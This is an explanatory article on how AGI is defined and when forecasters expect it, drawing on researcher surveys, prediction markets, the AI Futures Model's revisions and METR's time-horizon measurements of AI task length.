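# Does current AI progress imply AGI soon? The forecasts, the burden of proof and the obstacles skeptics name

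## What counts as AGI, and what a timeline claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). For years, AGI was the concern of a small group of researchers whom most of their field thought eccentric. It is now the stated goal of some of the largest AI companies.

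People disagree sharply about when AGI will come. Some expect it within a few years. They point to steady, measured improvement and hold that anyone who expects a long wait should say what will stop it. Skeptics, who doubt that AGI will come soon, reply that a trend proves nothing without an explanation, and they name abilities that current systems lack. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but it also arises because people use "AGI" for several different achievements and repeat forecast dates without their probabilities.

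### How current systems work

Today's leading systems start as a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, a computer runs large amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next piece a little better. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training process adjusts the weights to make behavior that earned a reward more likely. OpenAI used both stages for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that the company pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. After training, the developer stops adjusting the weights and puts the model to use.

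A trained model can still do better if it uses more computation on each answer, mostly by writing out intermediate reasoning before it replies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. It scored 17.5% at its low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, which is surprisingly higher than at the low setting.

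Developers also wrap models in software that lets them act as agents. The model proposes an action, such as running a program or clicking a button, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. This software can affect performance as much as the model does. Astra's best score on the same games was 99.9% with software that kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, and accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it.

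### The main tests for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the most detailed test. It requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test covers ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the score, and uses tasks adapted from those psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it.

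An average of this kind can hide a severe weakness in one area. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence should require adequacy in every area, because in people an extreme deficit in one usually impairs the whole. A system at 90% might be mildly weak everywhere, or excellent in nine areas and incapable in the tenth, and these two systems would perform very differently at work. Hendrycks and colleagues did not set out to measure performance at work, however. They call their target human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, and say they are not directly forecasting automation.

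*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems on performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. The comparison group is people who have the skill in question, so a system's French is compared with that of French speakers. Burnell and colleagues' later framework uses an easier comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Plenty of systems could do better at calculus than that sample but worse than people who know calculus.

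The ladder also shows how far apart other people's definitions of AGI are. Morris and colleagues put the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI on the lowest rung, "Emerging". The definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is three rungs higher, at "Exceptional".

The charter's test is about work, and so is a popular variant from the blogger Scott Alexander, which requires AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. This is closer to what most people want to know, but readers quote it and dispute the percentage on Astral Codex Ten. One objected that the last 10% probably contains the bottlenecks, where human work would become more valuable, so only 100% would mean that machines had taken over. Another pointed out that calculation was once much of knowledge work, but people stopped counting it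 after computers began doing it.

Automating all occupations is a much stricter standard. It includes plumbing, nursing and cooking, and it allows no exceptions. Surveys that use this wording get far later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies one advantage of this strictness: the target stays coherent even when a system's abilities are very uneven. But the remaining distance is then hard to judge. A system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

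The last group of tests concerns learning. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition, which Morris and colleagues review, also requires the system to be as reliable and resourceful as a person. Under tests like these, the number of skills a system already has matters much less than how much experience it needs to learn a new one and how often it then makes mistakes.

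### One system under five tests

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because its abilities are so uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. But its weights stay fixed while people use it, so although it can keep notes, it cannot become an experienced employee within months of joining a firm, as a new graduate can.

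A system that proves theorems but has no lasting memory of its own fails the test of the well-educated adult. It loses up to a tenth of the marks, and its theorems earn nothing extra, since the mathematics section runs only from arithmetic to calculus and GPT-5 already had full marks there. How many marks it loses depends on whether saved notes count as memory, because some of the storage tasks, such as recalling a story after a delay, look easy for a system that can write things down. No published score settles this, and the definition's website, maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues, still shows only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

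Astra arguably qualifies as "Competent AGI" on the DeepMind ladder, because that level covers most tasks and tolerates some failures. But the ladder also requires the ability to learn new skills. Astra learns a strange game within a session better than most people do. It is less clear whether it can learn a profession, and Burnell and colleagues find that there are hardly any good tests of learning, attention, metacognition (a system's monitoring of its own thinking) and social cognition. About the most anyone can claim is that Astra probably qualifies if the bar is the median and the tasks are short.

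Whether Astra passes the 90% test depends on how many jobs require knowledge that a worker picks up over months. If most do, Astra fails. It certainly fails the test that covers all occupations, because those include a great deal of physical work.

For the learning test, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public and counted the actions they took to finish each level. Astra, running in its best-performing software at its maximum setting, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating humans from machines. It still declines to call Astra AGI because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, whereas its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, including a trade that takes a year to learn.

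So the same machine fails three of these tests, arguably passes one, and passes the only part of the fifth that anyone has measured.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Several people said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived. The most careful case was a February comment in *Nature* by four academics, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from a definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and reject requirements that they think people impose only on machines. AGI need not be perfect, master every field or exceed all humans, they argue, because no human meets those standards. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California divides their evidence into three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary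 discovery. By her account, current models meet the first two tiers, and few humans meet the third.

Philosophers answered within days in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the professional blog Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin objected that a gigantic look-up table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test without being intelligent, so good output does not establish intelligence. This is a serious point about what intelligence is, but it has little bearing on forecasts, because employers and rival armies will care about the output.

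Daniel Story raises a more serious objection, that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do but later dismiss the tasks that need a body as an anthropocentric demand. Their treatment of learning has the same problem. Critics object that models need far more data than children, and Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true, but both masters can go on learning, so the analogy is a defence of slow learning, but not of a system that stops learning when training ends. One commenter, David Duffy, offered a better defence of such a system, that people with Korsakoff's syndrome are still generally intelligent even though they cannot form lasting new memories. This seems right. It also shows where the two sides disagree, since such a person may be intelligent by any decent standard and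 still be unable to learn a new job.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the evidence that AGI has arrived. They argue that companies can train for benchmarks, and that the original idea of AGI involved robustness in new situations and self-directed goals. Later results have weakened some of their case. They discounted AI proofs as fast recombination of known techniques, often on obscure problems, but that is hard to maintain after the mathematics of the following months. Astra's record on unfamiliar games is also the kind of evidence about novelty they wanted. Their remark that people still have to formulate the tasks and correct the results has held up better.

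The companies' own declarations rest on less argument. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He left it to users to decide whether the model qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He gave no definition, and Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had also made the claim in the spring, when his test was whether an agent could build a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. R&D World notes that in the same interview he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The computer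 scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old.

Anyone who adopts the least demanding definition of AGI can say it has existed since about 2023. From here on, AGI means AI that does roughly all human cognitive work, including the work that people learn by doing it. When that will arrive is an open question.

### How to read a timeline

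A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives. For each year, it gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the date when that chance reaches 50%. The tail is the probability that the milestone arrives much later or never. Forecasters like to quote medians partly because an average date can't be calculated once "never" has some probability.

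A median alone leaves out much of what a forecaster believes. For example, two imaginary forecasters, Ada and Bram, could both give 2035 as their median year for AGI at the end of 2026.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | Ada | Bram |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 30% | 4% |
| 2032 | 42% | 20% |
| 2035 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 62% | 90% |
| 2060 | 75% | 98% |

Ada thinks present methods will either produce AGI quickly or run into a fundamental obstacle. Bram thinks several ordinary problems remain and that each will take a few years to solve. Ada thinks AGI is more than seven times as likely to arrive in the next three years as Bram does, and she would want governments to prepare now. She also thinks it far more likely than Bram does that AGI will never arrive in their lifetimes.

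Ada and Bram will also react differently to the same news. Suppose 2029 ends without AGI. Ada removes the 30% assigned to the years through 2029 and has 70% left. Half of that is 35%, so the new median falls where the old column reaches 65%, around 2049. Bram removes only 4%, and the same calculation moves Bram's median to the middle of 2036. Three years without AGI move Ada's median back by more than a decade and Bram's by about six months, and both forecasters have been consistent.

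People misread real forecasts too. Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI, in the sense of the 90% test, by 2027. A reader on Astral Codex Ten replied that employment in knowledge work should then be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered a bet at three to one. Those odds are fair for a 25% event, but Alexander's 25% was for AGI, not for a collapse in employment. He separately gave a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than three years after it became able to do 90% of them. If the two estimates are independent, which another reader rightly doubted, the chance of AI taking over half of knowledge work by about 2030 through this fast route is one in sixteen. And if 2027 passes without AGI, that alone won't show the forecast was wrong, because an event with a 25% chance fails to happen three times in four.

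As of December 2026, a short timeline is one whose median falls within about five years, so by roughly the end of 2031, and "soon" covers the same period. A long timeline has a median more than ten years away, after 2036. Ada and Bram fall between the two. Earlier writers used "short" and "long" for much later dates, and some forecasts that once sounded bold would now count as long. Someone with a long timeline can still be seriously concerned about the near future, because a median of 2045 is consistent with a 10% chance of AGI by 2030.

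## When forecasters expect AGI

Published forecasts for AI that can match or beat people at nearly everything range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI. The rest comes from differences in which milestone the question described, who answered it and when.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The dates people usually quote come from the 2023 round, in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues.

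The survey asked researchers about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence is AI that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers' combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. Full automation of labor is the point at which someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave that a 50% chance only by 2116.

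These answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. The second date should be no later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay, but the survey didn't ask about deployment. AI Impacts defines the milestone by whether such machines "could be built", regardless of whether employers use them.

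Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They put the two questions to different groups, so individual researchers did not contradict themselves. They also told the group asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and they asked the other group about particular jobs before asking about all occupations. Someone who has just thought about when a machine could replace a surgeon may have noticed difficulties that the words "every task" don't bring to mind. The later date might then be the better considered one, or it might equally be an overreaction to a few hard examples. We can't tell which from the survey.

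In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions with equal weight and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting two such points instead of a median, but even these don't show how much respondents differ. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

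The bigger problem is that the 2047 forecast, though a decent record of what AI researchers thought, is three years old. The 2023 respondents answered before AI companies had agents that could do a day's programming, and the 2024 round also predates most of that progress. Both milestones are also harder to reach than AGI, because they include physical work and require machines to be cheaper than people.

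### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, surveys the same people every month to keep the answers up to date. Its panel includes computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) compares their views with the general public's.

The panel's best-known question describes three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but has not transformed much. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

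Readers pointed out that the panel had not answered that question. *Introducing LEAP* now gives the result in its original wording: the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario is the closest match. This is a predicted vote share, which can differ a lot from the probability of the scenario itself. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would answer 23% while giving the rapid scenario no chance. Another expert might see a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone would vote for the rapid scenario, expect no votes for it otherwise, and give the same answer. The panel's figure is therefore weak evidence about the probability of AGI by 2030, though it suggests that in late 2025 most of these experts did not expect their colleagues to be describing anything like AGI by then.

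### Metaculus and prediction markets

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, forecasts in early 2026 from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate from computing power centered on the 2030s. That is more than a decade earlier than the date researchers gave for AI that can do every task. But prediction markets need tests that a referee can apply to settle their questions, and these tests are odd substitutes for AGI.

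The main AGI question on Metaculus, a site where volunteers make and score predictions, requires a single system to do four things. It must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges who can send text, images and audio try to tell it from a person. It must direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. It must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject. And it must solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

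The exam and the programming problems were hard for AI when Metaculus users wrote the question but no longer are, so most of the remaining uncertainty is probably about the model car and the Turing test. A system could do all the office work in a country and still fail because its robot made a mistake assembling the car, or it could pass all four parts and be unable to learn a job over six months. The Metaculus date may still be close to the date of AGI, but that would be partly luck.

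### Company leaders and their staff

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, *AI 2027*, 2025). In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his forecast as evidence that AI progress may accelerate. The forecast is more useful than most because it includes a probability and a deadline, but it covers a narrower ability than AGI, since a system could be excellent at AI research and poor at other tasks, such as negotiation.

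Staff at these companies share their leaders' expectations. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic employees and American adults for *The AI expectations gap* and found that 91% of the employees and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Some of this gap reflects the employees' jobs, because programming is what AI does best. It may also reflect what employees see before the public does.

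Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that AI would set off explosive growth in its own abilities, but 20 of the 25 interviewees counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

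AI company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic in the recent past, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That is a reason not to dismiss their dates as advertising, even though investors reward optimism. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose members wrote *AI 2027*, also gives the companies' expectations a little weight in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It argues that if nobody at these companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't happen by then, so the fact that some of them do expect it must count for something.

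### How the AI Futures Model works

The same group maintains the most detailed public model of when AGI will arrive. Its forecasts concern four milestones:

- An automated coder (AC) is AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding systems.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
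- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all of them.

TED-AI is the closest of the four to AGI, but it is more demanding, because AGI needs to match what humans can do but doesn't need to match the top expert in every field.

The model starts with projections of how much computing power and how many researchers the leading company will have. It uses these to calculate the growth of "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method achieves the same capability with half the computation, effective compute doubles. Each author supplies a range of values for the uncertain quantities. The software draws from those ranges many times and simulates a future for each draw, which produces a distribution of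 dates.

The model first calculates how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The December 2025 version did this using time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons for software work. The model extends the trend until it reaches a horizon the forecaster thinks is long enough for an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, at first set this at three years with an 80% success rate.

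However, nobody knows the right threshold, and by August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to see this as a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. People also disagree about whether the doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) will shrink, and the answer can change the forecast date substantially.

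They therefore added two other methods. The one they trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

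The same arithmetic shows which of these estimates matter most. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the other two.

| Estimates | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's own | 21 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | 33 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 |

Raising the threshold by more than half adds only four months, so uplift avoids much of the trouble with time horizons. But the date then depends heavily on how useful AI is today, which people also disagree about. The figure of 1.2 is the top of the range from a METR study, and METR thinks it is too low because programmers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. The figure of 4, the average from Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its own staff, is probably too high. The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys,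 after a correction for an unusually strong model. Lifland and colleagues argue that even biased surveys can be used to estimate the rate of growth if the bias stays about the same over time.

The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability, and capability has been rising by roughly 15 points a year. The method is to extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a cruder version. Leading companies earned about $20 billion a year in late 2025, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. AI Futures Project gave this some weight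 but noted that revenue trends change all the time and that no particular revenue counts as AGI.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date for an automated coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement deserves less weight than he gives it, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all use the same projection of effective compute. The authors say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but concede they may have been unconsciously biased.

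The model's next stage after coding is research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn the right lessons from them. Faster coding lets a company run more experiments, and better taste makes each one more productive. Both speed up the search for better AI, which then has better taste. If each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier, progress accelerates until physical limits or a shortage of computing power stop it. The simulation follows this loop through SAR and TED-AI to superintelligence. An August update added the time it takes to train a new AI before a discovery becomes useful, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

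Estimates of AI's research taste can move the forecast date of superintelligence by more than a year. *TasteVal* (2026) measured taste with tasks on which AI systems and human experts ran experiments, and estimated that the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had overtaken the experts. Putting that estimate and its recent trend into the AI Futures Model moved the model's median date from mid-2030 to late 2028. The paper calls this substitution naive, and its tasks were designed to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback, unlike much real research.

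### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures forecasts moved later for most of 2025 and earlier in 2026. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year (their mode), but many readers took it as their median. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, was 2031 when *AI 2027* appeared. It moved to 2033 in July, after corrections to the group's earlier model and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and to 2035 by November.

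The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because its authors now expected less help from AI in the years before full automation. News stories treated this as a retreat. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their views had shifted gradually. They also changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default instead of Lifland's later ones. Press reports in October 2026 still said that Kokotajlo had pushed AGI back to 2034, although the group had moved its dates earlier twice since the winter.

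The first of those moves came in April. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. New models had kept to the faster trend in time horizons since 2024, and Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he reduced the required horizon from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Outside the tests, Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

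The August update moved the dates only slightly. It estimated that events were running at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of that pace. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

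They reached the 2027 date in several ways. Simple extrapolations of research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolations of other measures gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the existing model's simulated futures in which AI was already multiplying progress by 1.7, and the median date among those was February 2027. That result is fragile because it relies on a small and unusual set of simulations from a model whose predictions had just proved badly wrong. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true overall speedup were as low as 1.3. The extrapolations are not very independent either, since several use Anthropic's figures about itself.

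Still, the reversal makes sense. In December the authors had pushed their dates later, largely because they expected AI to contribute little to research before it could do all the coding. METR's estimate, if it is right, contradicts that assumption. The December revision is therefore a weaker reason for caution in late 2026, because one of its main premises is now in serious doubt.

The METR report changed many other people's minds. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, collects their reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz thinks they are moving in the right direction but is unimpressed by the drama. He argues that people who needed METR's confirmation should have changed their minds earlier, because Anthropic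 and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He also worries that some are now going too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

### Why a broad distribution is still reasonable

One reason is the record of revisions. Lifland moved his median date for TED-AI four years later over seven months, then several years earlier over the next twelve. He was careful and explained each change. If careful people can move that far in a year, the next year's evidence could move them again, in either direction. A forecast that leaves almost no probability outside 2027 and 2028 does not account for this.

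Exponential growth makes the problem worse. In the uplift calculation above, different plausible estimates of how useful AI is today changed the date by 20 months, even without any disagreement about the future. Mowshowitz makes the same point about acceleration, that small errors in a compounding growth rate become large errors in the date.

The model may also be wrong in ways that its inputs don't capture. In August Brendan Halstead, one of its authors, lowered its probabilities to allow for problems nobody had thought of. He cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. In November the authors tried to work out why the model had failed to predict METR's estimate, but could not reach a firm conclusion. Until they do, it is hard to know whether the repaired version will fail too.

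Finally, these dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Since August, AI Futures has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically possible. A forecast for the actual world must also include the chance of a pause or binding limits. If someone gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent that, the overall chance falls to 40% and the median moves past the end of 2027.

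## The argument that measured trends lead to AGI soon

One simple argument lies behind most of the early dates:

1. Measured AI capability has risen steadily for years.
2. What drives it, mainly computing power, data and research effort, will keep growing.
3. The measurements track what AGI needs.
4. On those measurements, AGI is only a few doublings away.
5. So AGI is likely to arrive soon.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. If someone is certain of the past trend and gives each of the other three premises an 80% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance that all of them hold is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). AGI could still come soon by another route. Whether chips, power, data and money can keep growing is a large, separate subject. The rest of the argument depends on how people measure AI progress, especially on METR's time horizons.

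### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. Early models fail nearly every question, later ones answer nearly all of them correctly, and after that the benchmark can't measure further progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale by using the time each takes a skilled person.

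The study used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. One mid-range task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. A program scores every answer.

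METR then timed people with relevant skills on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explains why METR measures task length. Models could already answer olympiad questions that nearly everyone would get wrong, yet they failed at errands, so METR wanted a measure that depended less on rare expertise and more on something like the number of steps a task takes.

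Finally, each AI attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α is the AI's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which the right-hand side equals zero, because the odds of success are then even. The 80% horizon is the shorter t at which the odds of success are four to one.

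In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% ones, and this ratio determines how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. The odds of success fall from four to one to even over 2.3 doublings of task length, so each doubling divides them by about 1.8. An AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 35% of twenty-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks. METR does not count the AI's own working time, though people often take the horizon for the time an AI can work on its own. An AI might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

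### How fast capability has risen

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, and it had. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new figures mostly fell within the old error bars, but the recent trend was steeper. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone.

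In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecast much too conservative. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

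The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected METR's figures for two of the models in between.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | tdo |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | tdo |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
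| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the increase is far too large for those changes to explain.

The research group Epoch AI measures progress in a different way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, stitched many benchmarks together into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out its formula:

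score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If α is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, a model level with it scores 50%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch, which first put GPT-5 at 2.7, now puts it at 150 on a different scale.

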